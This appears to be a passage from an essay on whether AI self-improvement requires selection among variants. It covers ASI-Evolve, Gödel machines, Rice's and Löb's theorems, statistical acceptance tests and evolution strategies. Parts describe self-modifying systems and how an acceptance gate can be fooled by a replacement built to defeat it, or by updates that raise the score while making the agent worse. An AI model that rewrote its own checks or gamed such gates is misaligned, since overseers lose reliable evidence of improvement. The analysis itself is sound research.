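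At least for human problem solving, then, only the weakest sense of "blind" is defensible. That sense is enough to support Campbell's conclusion that untested ideas need testing, but it gives no reason to think that proposals have to be random or that a system should ignore what it knows when making them.

### Whether knowledge is stored selection

Campbell answered critics who pointed to expertise by arguing that the knowledge guiding today's guesses was itself won by earlier trial and error, and now stands in for it. An animal that can see a cliff doesn't have to walk off it to discover it. Vision replaces many fatal trials, but it evolved through the deaths of animals that saw less well. Campbell described a hierarchy of such substitutes, from movement to the senses to thought, each of which spares the organism some slower or more dangerous kind of trial.

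The reply may well be right about where knowledge came from. A critic who says that an engineer's good guesses owe nothing to selection has to explain how engineers got so good at guessing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* defends the general principle as the simpler view, since foreknowledge would need an extra explanation, such as design by God, but concedes that the principle isn't self-evident. The site's companion page, *The trial-and-error method*, drops the word "blind" because people solving problems often make informed and guided choices.

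But the reply concerns only the past, so it doesn't settle how an AI could improve itself in the future. Engineers developed the pocket calculator through a good deal of trial and error, but it doesn't use trial and error to add. Cziko's own defence has the same gap. He says that any instructionist mechanism must owe its origin to earlier selection, but even if that is true, the mechanism need not operate by selection now. An AI system might likewise inherit all of human science, all of it gained through trial and error, and then derive its next ten improvements without a single failure.

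Kronfeldner objects for a different reason, arguing that a scientist's knowledge directs new ideas even though it came from earlier selection. Some of Campbell's defenders see no real difference between expertise and ordinary evolution, because earlier selection also limits which variants can appear in biology. An animal with a half-formed wing, for example, is unlikely to have descendants with an arm in its place. Kronfeldner thinks these defenders confuse where knowledge came from with what it does. A giraffe's environment includes trees, which are not a product of earlier selection among giraffes. A scientist's new ideas have to fit existing knowledge, which is a product of earlier selection among ideas but also directs the scientist toward ideas that fit it.

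Part of Campbell's reply still holds. Inherited knowledge has limits, and it can be wrong about cases just beyond those anyone has checked. A system that relied on an old rule about which training methods work might find that the rule fails for much larger models. It would then need evidence to revise the rule. So the reply supports a need for tests at the limits of what a system knows, but it doesn't show how often a system would reach those limits or how many failures it would have to go through there.

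### A system that reads before it tries

Researchers can check how blind such trials are in practice by studying AI systems that do research. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) describes one built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two partner institutions. In each round, a language model receives some of the system's past attempts and relevant notes from the research literature, then writes a new program and explains the idea behind it. The system runs and scores the program. An analyzer then reads the full logs, works out what went well or badly, and writes a short report that later rounds can use.

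Xu and colleagues reject blind search. Testing one candidate can take hours of computing, so they conclude that the system "cannot afford to explore blindly". Its largest task was to design a better version of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. It started from a human design, DeltaNet, and they gave it about 150 notes from 100 papers.

Over 1,773 rounds the system produced 1,350 candidates, and 105 beat DeltaNet when Xu and colleagues tested them in models of about 340 million parameters. They then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 across 16 benchmarks, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a stronger human design. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points and did worse than Mamba2. These gains are real but small, and this isn't recursive self-improvement, because they went into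 other models and the language model that proposed the designs did not get better at proposing them.

The proposals were directed rather than random, since the model drew on text about what tends to work and why earlier attempts failed. They were still unjustified. More than nine in ten candidates fell short, and if the system could have predicted which ones would, it need not have written them. The same thing happened when it designed reinforcement learning algorithms. In 300 rounds it found 10 that beat the human baseline on a small model, and only 3 of those gave statistically significant gains in every area tested on a larger one.

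Xu and colleagues also traced where the attention designs came from. Of these, 51.7 percent came from the literature, 38.2 percent came from the system's own experience, and 10.1 percent were novel, drawing on neither. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from experience rose to 44.8 percent and the novel share fell to 6.6 percent. Designs based on experience were about 17 percent more likely than average to succeed, and novel ones about 35 percent less likely. Information helped, as Campbell's critics would expect, but not enough for the system to skip testing.

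In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the system without its notes from the literature, and separately without its analyzer. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Without the notes, the system scored low for longer, then improved sharply once it had built up enough experience of its own. With the notes but without the analyzer, it started well and then mostly levelled off. The comparison is rough, because they ran each version only three times and the problem was fairly easy. It suggests that inherited knowledge saves a system many early trials, and that learning from its own results matters more later.

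The failure rate would not be the same for all possible designers. With 105 successes in 1,350 candidates, the system needed about 13 candidates for each success. A designer who was right half the time would need two on average, and one who was always right would need only one, leaving nothing to select. Campbell's argument implies that no designer can always be right about genuinely new things. That is plausible, but the argument does not establish how often a very well-informed designer must be wrong.

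### Selection inside one mind

The trials can also be imagined. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes Skinnerian creatures, which try out actions and repeat the ones that work, from Popperian creatures, which first test actions in an inner model of the world. A Popperian animal can imagine jumping a stream, judge that it would fall in, reject the idea, and walk round to the bridge instead.

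ASI-Evolve has something like this step. Before it trains a model with a new attention design, a program checks the code to see whether the design would run too slowly or let the model see the words it is supposed to predict. Designs that fail this check use no training time. ASI-Evolve also starts by training small models, with about 20 million parameters, as stand-ins for larger ones. An AI system that understood its own workings well enough could presumably do much more of the testing before building anything, so that it might consider a hundred changes to itself and build one.

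But an inner test is only as accurate as the model behind it. If the animal underestimates the width of the stream, it can fall in even though its imagined jump succeeded. The checking program can't predict whether a design will learn well, so the system still has to train the design. A self-improving system would therefore need some contact with the world to keep its inner model accurate, but it could get this from measurements and occasional checks, without building every rival version.

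Selection inside a mind also looks unlike evolution. Kronfeldner notes that people usually consider ideas one after another. The best idea doesn't become common in a person's head by being copied. Simonton likewise thinks that people rarely compare several ideas at once, because working memory is too small. A computer has room for a population of ideas, but that doesn't mean it needs one.

Gabora (2013), a critic of the theory, describes it as the claim that a creator mutates an idea in many ways, selects the fittest versions, and repeats this until an idea is good enough. In such a search, new ideas inherit features from earlier ones, but Campbell's premises don't require this. Someone who knows that a solution might fail has a reason to test it, and may have a reason to think of another if it fails, but the next idea doesn't have to be based on the previous one.

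ASI-Evolve goes beyond what the argument requires. It stores past attempts and picks parents among them, so it is a population search. In the circle problem, the rule for picking parents affected the results. A rule that favours high scorers but still tries neglected attempts matched the best known result in as few as 17 rounds. With the same language model, a rule that deliberately preserves variety took 79. Xu and colleagues think a well-informed system needs less enforced variety. Choosing parents at random did worse than either rule in the long run, so the scores helped in choosing parents as well as in deciding when to stop.

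Those results bear on whether a population is an advantage, which is a question for experiment. Campbell's argument shows at most that generating and testing candidates is necessary, and a single system could do both internally. A lone AI that thought of one change at a time, checked each against what it knew and dropped the ones that failed would meet all his requirements without making a second version of itself.

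## Whether proof could replace trial

A system that tests its ideas in an inner model can still go wrong if the model is wrong. Proof would be safer, because a proved conclusion is true whenever its assumptions are. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the clearest design for self-improvement by proof, a theoretical program called the Gödel machine. The program makes no rival versions of itself and rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

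### How a Gödel machine improves itself

The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and may start out mediocre. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs that some change to the software would be useful. The change can affect any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Proofs start from axioms, which are statements that the machine uses without proving them. Some describe the hardware, specifying how each instruction changes the memory. Others state the machine's own starting code, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain the means to print itself out. Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability, what the designers know about the environment, and rewards and penalties, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into something. The axioms also define the utility function, typically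 the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher runs short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that write proofs line by line. Each line has to be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something that the machine has just observed in its own memory. A proof technique therefore can't write an invalid step. The technique also proposes code that would carry out the rewrite.

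The machine acts when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified form, it is

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

where u is the expected utility from then on. The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the theorem takes time. If the machine finishes checking before t, it hands control to the new code when t arrives.

If the machine finds a way to double the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the moment it takes to install, without calculating the utility of making the change or of not making it. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with 100 years to live that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. In another of his examples, a machine deletes its proof searcher because all it needs to do is repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible.

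If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a target theorem has to show that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is "globally optimal" and that the machine can't get stuck on a change that is merely better than its current code. But the switch is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the current proof searcher, and the result assumes that the axioms are consistent. The new code need not be the best possible program, and the machine may never find a target theorem.

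The Gödel machine, even as a design on paper, counts against the claim that self-improvement needs selection among agents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many useful changes such a machine could prove to be useful.

### Improvements that nobody can prove

A Gödel machine ignores every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this, and argues that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But AI developers routinely adopt changes without proof, by running the changed version and comparing scores. Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding more computer code to the training data would make a language model better at reasoning. A proof would need axioms about what the data contain, how gradient descent responds to them, and what people will ask the model to do, and nobody has such axioms. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise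 think that formal reasoning can handle uncertainty, but that the model and the proof are hard to obtain in practice. Better theorem-proving software would speed up the search for proofs, but it wouldn't supply the missing axioms.

The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher works in rounds, doubling the total time in each round and giving shorter proof techniques a larger share. If there are 16 possible instructions, a technique of ten instructions gets about one trillionth of the time, so a round long enough to run it for 1,000 steps may take about a quadrillion steps. Schmidhuber proves that the search is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, but here that factor is about a trillion. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it would have to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher.

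### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits any automatic check on whether a change is an improvement. It shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. Performing better than the current version is one such behaviour.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how to build a program that any given gate will misjudge. A gate is a program that examines the current agent and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. Suppose that success means printing 1, and the current agent prints 0. The replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the current agent and itself. If the gate accepts, the replacement prints 0, which is no improvement, and if the gate rejects, it prints 1, which is. The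 gate is wrong in both cases. The same problem affects a gate that makes random choices, if it always finishes and has to be right at least two times in three. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but doesn't stop it from existing.

This result applies to every automatic gate, including a score that decides which of a thousand variants will have descendants, so it doesn't support evolution over proof. The methods fail in different ways. A sound proof checker never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. Tests can accept good changes that have no proof, along with bad changes whose faults don't appear in the tests.

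The theorem also doesn't make self-improvement impossible, because it is about gates that have to be right for all programs. Schmidhuber points out that a machine with a limited life deals with only a limited number of events. Moser and colleagues show that under similar limits, with a finite list of candidates and a time limit for testing each one, a gate can try them all and will find one that scores better within the limit if the list contains one. The program that contradicts the gate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit.

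However, the gate then guarantees only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions that become faster at some tasks while losing the ability to do others. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved, but too slowly to count | Solved in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
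| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the score, even though each one makes the agent worse. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another difficulty arises when the new version will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, which create successors similar to themselves, which create further successors in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as one of trust. If all the agents share the same axioms, the first agent can trust the later ones by proving that whatever they conclude will be true. (Whether successors would keep the same goals is a broader question.)

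For example, suppose a machine runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it can prove from its axioms that opening the valve is safe. It could hand control to a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. First, though, it has to prove that every valve the successor opens will be safe to open. It can easily prove that the successor opens a valve only when the axioms prove this to be safe. To finish the argument, it needs the following step for each valve:

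*If the axioms prove that opening this valve is safe, then opening it is safe.*

Löb's theorem makes this step useless. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system that trusts itself about a statement in this way can immediately prove the statement. The machine can therefore prove the step only for valves that its axioms already prove safe. It would have to settle every case beforehand, but it was building the successor to settle cases it hadn't reached. If it could prove the step for every valve, it could prove every valve safe to open, including one that would flood the plant.

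The proof of the theorem relies on a self-referential sentence. Write S for "opening this valve is safe". Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if the axioms prove L, then S". The machine can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the axioms prove L. Then they also prove that they prove L. Putting these together, they prove S.
2. By the trusting step, S is true.
3. So if the axioms prove L, then S. This is exactly what L states, so the machine has now proved L.
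4. Since the axioms do prove L, it follows from line 3 that S is true.

Nothing in this argument depends on any fact about the valve.

The same problem arises before the machine modifies itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the machine can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. Schmidhuber's optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove this from those axioms. A rewrite that only speeds up the existing reasoning may avoid part of the difficulty. The old and new versions would reach the same conclusions, so the machine might be able to prove that the new one is better without proving that either is sound.

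Several partial remedies exist, each with a drawback. One is to give the successor weaker axioms. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions that ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, can prove the consistency of any finite selection of its own axioms. But if every successor has to reason from fewer axioms than its builder, a long line of successors eventually runs out of axioms.

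Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements. Any such logic must drop or restrict something the four-line argument uses, so agents lose a way of reasoning that normally seems sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency* instead adds a notion of what a system may assert, and lets the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, similarly suggests keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed, which might make useful properties easier to prove.

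The remaining option is to settle for less than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that revises its estimates when it receives new arguments, and could also revise them when it receives evidence that a good argument exists. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a procedure, but the 2022 paper gives no clear picture of how one would work. None of these remedies involves selection among agents. The theorem prevents a certain kind of certainty, and a system that can do without certainty could rely on how well its reasoning has worked so far.

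### Selection among proofs

The proof searcher generates and tests proof techniques one after another. Most prove nothing useful, and it discards them. An optional extension adds inheritance by storing each technique that succeeds, so that later techniques can copy and edit it. The searcher then spends half its time on techniques that begin with the most recent successful one. The stored techniques form a kind of archive that contains only successes.

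The Gödel machine still uses selection, but it selects among proofs instead of agents. This fits Campbell's view that new knowledge requires trials, because the machine can't tell beforehand which technique will work. Long multiplication needs no such trials, but no algorithm can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether a proof exists. A machine meant to find proofs on all kinds of subjects therefore probably can't avoid searching.

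The machine can try out proof techniques without making variants of itself. Each technique is a short program inside one machine, so a failed one wastes computing time but never puts a worse version of the machine in control. Schmidhuber says part of the design's purpose is to replace slow tests with faster proofs of how the tests would turn out. He also points out that if the score is the total reward over a lifetime, properly testing one way of behaving takes a whole lifetime, so a lone machine could test only one.

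Searching for proofs is at a disadvantage because a proof technique either reaches a target theorem or doesn't, while many ordinary tests can measure partial progress. The search resembles the 20-switch puzzle when the score rises only if every switch is right. The machine also still depends on observation for its axioms about the environment, and Schmidhuber lets it record the results of its own computations as theorems because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does.

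### Accepting a rewrite on statistical evidence

If a system can't prove that a change is an improvement, it can test the change and accept a small risk of being wrong. Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system proposes a change, freezes the new version, and compares it with the current one on newly drawn tasks. It adopts the new version only if a version no better than the current one would be very unlikely to do so well.

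A small risk adds up over many rewrites. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of accepting a useless change. If the system tests 40 useless changes independently, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. With 100 useless changes, it is over 99 percent.

Wu and colleagues therefore set an error budget for the whole series of tests. For a total risk of 5 percent, one way to divide it is to allow test number k a risk of

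0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

The first test can have at most a 2.5 percent chance of a false acceptance, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of these limits, which is never more than 5 percent however many tests there are. The tests don't have to be independent, as long as each is valid given everything that happened before it.

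One form of the test works like a series of bets with imaginary money. It starts with one unit and, on each task, bets part of the money that the candidate will do better than the incumbent. If the candidate is no better on average, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The first test can therefore accept a candidate at 40 units, while the tenth requires 2,200.

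This protects the system from bad changes but makes it miss more good ones. Wu and colleagues calculate that a modest improvement would pass a test of up to 512 tasks 29 percent of the time at the full 5 percent level, but less than 5 percent of the time at the tenth test's level. They also prove that a system with such a budget will accept only a finite number of changes if there is a fixed limit on the strength of evidence from any single test. To keep improving indefinitely, it would have to collect increasingly strong evidence.

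They tried the method on a problem small enough that they could calculate the right answers. A program had to choose one of seven settings for a standard method of numerical integration, and they simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one false acceptance. With the error budget there were none, and the final success rate was 77.7 percent instead of 75.8, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level, with no overall budget, also led to no false acceptances and needed fewer evaluations. When the program had to meet a stricter standard of accuracy, even the eight-task check led to no false acceptances.

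In simulations with artificial effects, the budget reduced false acceptances from 3–4 percent of runs with ordinary tests to about 0.2 percent. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and the system ended up performing worse because it also rejected more real improvements. These results support careful testing more than a strict limit over the whole life of the system.

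Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. A version with a lower learning rate scored about 12 points higher than its parent in 25,000 comparisons, so it became the incumbent. The next candidate, trained from that version, had seemed 0.4 points better during development, but the advantage disappeared in a new set of 25,000 comparisons, so they kept the incumbent.

A less strict method limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, apply it to agents that rewrite their own harness. Each accepted change makes the next test easier to pass, because one mistake among twenty accepted changes is a smaller proportion than one among two. The researchers tested the method with two language models on two sets of reading questions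 and one set of programming problems. When the agents accepted any change that raised the validation score, an average of 45.6 percent of accepted changes were not real improvements. The new method reduced this to 2.8 percent and produced higher final scores than two earlier statistical methods. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how much repeated use of the same validation tasks can inflate a candidate's score.

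Statistical tests also leave less of the system open to change than Schmidhuber intended. A Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher, but Wu and colleagues don't let the system alter the tests, the data for them or the record of the budget. Their guarantee covers only the chosen score, so the agent with six tasks could pass every test while getting worse.

Neither proof nor trial needs a population, since both are forms of single-line selection. Missing axioms and slow proof searches are good reasons to test a changed version, but they don't affect how many versions to keep.

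Giving up proof does lose something, because a target theorem compares a switch with everything the search might find later, whereas a statistical test compares the candidate only with the incumbent. A single line of descent can therefore get stuck when two changes help only in combination, or adopt a change that makes later improvements harder to find. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues report a related problem in coding agents that edit their own code, where a high benchmark score doesn't reliably show that an agent will lead to better successors. A population might partly restore what is lost without proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proofs with benchmark tests, keeps an archive of past agents instead of a single incumbent.

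## Gradients, prediction and how much each trial teaches

Testing one variant of an AI system can take hours of computing and may produce only a single number. Gradient descent already adjusts a neural network's weights without most such tests, so training them doesn't require selection among variants. Whether selection has an advantage, there or elsewhere, depends on how much a system learns from each test and how much it could have worked out in other ways.

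### What a winner reveals

Suppose a program makes N variants and the only feedback is which one scored best. That feedback has N possible values, so it provides at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. This maximum rises by one bit each time the number of variants doubles. It is 1 bit for two variants, about 4.9 bits for 30, and 20 bits for 1,048,576.

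With inheritance, selection needs far fewer tests to gain each bit of information. The puzzle with 20 on-off switches takes 20 bits to solve, and single-line selection gains one bit per test because it keeps the information from earlier tests.

Unlike a single test score, a gradient gives a direction for changing the whole network. Working backwards through a network takes roughly twice as much computing as running it forwards, so a developer can get a slope for every weight with about three times the computing of one evaluation. For a model with a billion weights, that is a billion numbers, though they contain less than a billion bits of useful knowledge because they all come from one batch of text and many of them are mostly noise.

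The log₂ N limit applies to what a program learns from the ranking, but the variants can contain far more information. ASI-Evolve, the research system that designed new versions of attention, needed about 13 candidates for each success, so finding a successful one provided about 3.7 bits of information. An attention design takes far more than that to specify, and the rest came from the language model that proposed the designs, the notes it had read and the results of earlier rounds. When proposals are well informed, selection can be useful even though the program learns very little from each round.

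### Estimating a slope from random trials

Evolution strategies get more out of each batch by using all the scores instead of only the winner's. Write θ for the current weights and f for the score. Each trial adds a list of random numbers ε, one for each weight, multiplied by a small size σ. After n trials, the program estimates the gradient as

(1 / nσ) × Σ [f(θ + σεᵢ) − f(θ)] × εᵢ

and moves θ a small step in that direction. A perturbation that raised the score pulls the weights toward it, and one that lowered the score pushes them away. None of the tested variants replaces the parent.

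To see how good the estimate is, suppose the score has a constant slope s in d dimensions, and the random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. We can rotate the axes so that one points straight uphill, and call the component of εᵢ along that axis uᵢ. Trial i changes the score by σ × s × uᵢ, so it contributes s × uᵢ × εᵢ to the average.

Along the uphill axis, the contribution is s × uᵢ², which averages s. Over n trials, its mean square is s²(1 + 2/n). On each of the other d − 1 axes, the contribution is s × uᵢ times an unrelated random number. It averages zero, but chance leaves a mean square of s²/n. The squared length of the whole estimate is therefore, on average,

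s² × (1 + 2/n + (d − 1)/n) = s² × (n + d + 1)/n

The true gradient has squared length s², so the squared alignment between the two is about

n / (n + d + 1)

An alignment of 1 means the estimate points straight uphill, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the slope. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves a more general theorem about the estimate's variance, and the same formula follows from it.

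With 30 trials and a billion weights, the squared alignment is 30 / 1,000,000,031, or about 3 in 100 million. The estimate is about a hundredth of a degree from perpendicular to the true gradient. Raising the squared alignment to one half would take about a billion trials per step, while computing the gradient itself takes about as much computation as three trials.

This seemed to restrict the method to small networks or very large populations. In 2017 Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train game-playing networks, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. The machines had to exchange only scores, so the researchers could spread the work over more than a thousand of them, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes. According to a reader's 2020 notes on the paper, which have the same title, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much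 data as A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, but less computation. Several later studies used the method on networks of up to about three million weights.

### Thirty trials for billions of weights

Language models have thousands of times as many weights, yet the method works on them with very few trials. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight of models with up to 8 billion of them, using 30 perturbed copies per step. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the result with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

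| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of evaluations on training questions. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for all the evolution strategy runs, so the comparison doesn't seem to favor their method.

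Another comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), found a smaller difference using a newer model with 4 billion weights, trained on four tasks. On Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 75.1 percent after 100 steps and 78.6 after 300, against 74.5 for GRPO. On chemistry questions, it was behind GRPO after 100 steps and slightly ahead after 300. So the advantage in the table may depend a good deal on the model and on how well each method was set up. How 30 nearly useless directions could add up to any progress still needs explaining.

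Most of the wasted movement probably does no harm. The formula measures how much of a step goes sideways, but not how much the sideways movement lowers the score. If the score hardly changes in most directions, the weights can drift a long way in those directions while slowly improving in the few that matter. If only 200 directions affect the score, thirty trials give a squared alignment of 30/231, or about 13 percent, within those directions, however many billions of other weights there are.

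Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had already found, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, that fine-tuning within a space of few dimensions can work as well as adjusting every weight. Qiu and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) developed the idea in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, arguing that a small number of sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement.

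Hoy and colleagues measured the drift directly. If nearly all the movement is random, the squared length of the total change in the weights should be about α² × d × T / N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of trials per step. For their model, this gives lengths of about 87 after the first task and 173 after all four, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO's changes had lengths of only 1.0 and 1.8, although the accuracies were similar.

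The drift does some harm. After training on the four tasks with the evolution strategy, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, but with GRPO it rose to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, however, the model gained 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and lost 1.3 with GRPO.

### Progress when every variant is worse

The method can keep improving a model even when it finds almost no better variants to move toward. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) scored the parent along with its 30 perturbed copies at every step. In their main runs, a model with 7 billion weights learned small Sudoku puzzles and Countdown from 800 problems each. Early on, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through training, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving.

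The copies were worse because the perturbations were large enough to damage the model. But in so many dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length, so they do roughly the same damage. The remaining differences between the copies' scores show which copies moved in a direction that raises the score. If the parent scores 70 and two copies score 52 and 58, the difference between the copies is still a clue to the slope.

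Smaller perturbations did produce copies that beat the parent, but training was much slower because the score jumps slightly with tiny changes to the weights, and these jumps hid the slope. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving only in the direction of the best of the 30 copies, shortened to the length of a normal step. The model improved, but less than when they averaged all 30.

They estimate that the model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. The alignment formula gives a similar ratio for 7 billion weights and 30 trials. The effect was strongest when the training problems stayed the same from step to step.

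A rule that accepted a variant only if it beat the current model would have stopped these runs. The copies were used to estimate the slope, so none of them had to be a better model. Despite the method's name, the results are therefore weak evidence that AI needs selection among variants. They show that a system with no gradient can improve through random trials if it has a good starting point.

The importance of the starting point is clearest when a program makes only one round of guesses. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 random changes to a trained model's weights, tested each changed model, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion weights, though running 50 models requires more computation for each answer. Some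 of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

On some tasks, the single best guess did fairly well. Picking one model out of 5,000 gives at most 12.3 bits of information, so only a little information separated the trained model from a version that was noticeably better at a narrow task. Gan and Isola found that such versions are more common near larger models. They are extremely rare near small or untrained models, where a smarter search such as gradient descent is important. Trial and error worked with 5,000 guesses in this experiment because gradient descent had already brought the model close to these better versions.

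Starting from random weights takes far more trials. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster version of evolution strategies called EGGROLL. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and EGGROLL can build a perturbation for all of them from two lists of 4,096 numbers. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this shortcut adds only 0.098 percent to the variance of the estimate. They also tested each direction once instead of twice, and the models did significantly better for the same training time in 11 of 14 comparisons.

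Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch using only whole numbers, which ordinary gradient methods don't handle well. Its error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a different kind of network trained by gradient descent. Both results are poor, since good language models need about 1 bit per byte. The experiment shows that training without gradients is possible, but it doesn't come close to showing that this is a good way to train a large model.

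### What a score leaves out

Some problems are practically impossible to solve from scores alone, however cleverly a program uses them. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model for studying this in his paper *Evolvability*, which first appeared in 2006. An organism in the model is a rule that gives a yes-or-no response to each situation. Its fitness is how closely its responses agree, on average, with the ideal ones. In each generation it has a limited number of mutants, and each mutant is tested in a limited number of situations. If some mutants do noticeably better than the organism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that does about as well replaces it. An ideal rule counts as evolvable if this process gets close to it in a time that doesn't explode as the problem gets bigger.

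In 2008 Vitaly Feldman showed that what can evolve in Valiant's model is exactly what a learner could learn by proposing rules and being told only how well each one correlates with the ideal rule. An ordinary learner can also look at individual cases with their correct answers, so it can learn everything that can evolve and some things that can't. Selection is therefore never necessary, at least in Valiant's model.

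Parity functions are the standard example of the difference. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches and lights exactly when an odd number of the switches in a secret set are on. A program has to find the set, and its score is how often its guess predicts the lamp correctly over all possible settings.

Every wrong guess scores exactly 50 percent. A guess that leaves out one switch does no better than one that gets ten switches wrong, so selection never has a slightly better variant to keep and must search blindly among about a million possible sets. A learner that looks at individual cases can turn on switch 7 alone and see whether the lamp lights. If it does, switch 7 is in the set, and 20 such tests identify the whole set. Even if the learner can't choose the settings, each case gives it an equation, and a few more than 20 random cases are usually enough to solve for the set.

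Gradient descent usually fails on large parity problems too, because the average gradient is almost the same whichever set is correct, so this example doesn't favour it. The learner succeeds by reasoning about separate cases, which would also become very hard if the lamp were sometimes wrong.

Few engineering problems are as unforgiving as parity, but many scores hide useful details. A benchmark score of 62 percent doesn't show that a program failed every question containing a negative number. ASI-Evolve's analyzer could detect such a pattern because it reads the full logs of each attempt. A self-improving system that can identify why a variant failed should need fewer variants than one that receives only the total score.

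### Foresight and small steps

Yudkowsky made a more general case for foresight over evolution in online essays from 2007 and 2008. Natural selection can't preserve a harmful change for the sake of its later usefulness, whereas an engineer can plan several changes that help only in combination. Selection also spreads improvements slowly and unreliably. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population. If it does, it takes an average of 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000. An engineer can put a good idea into every copy of a product at once.

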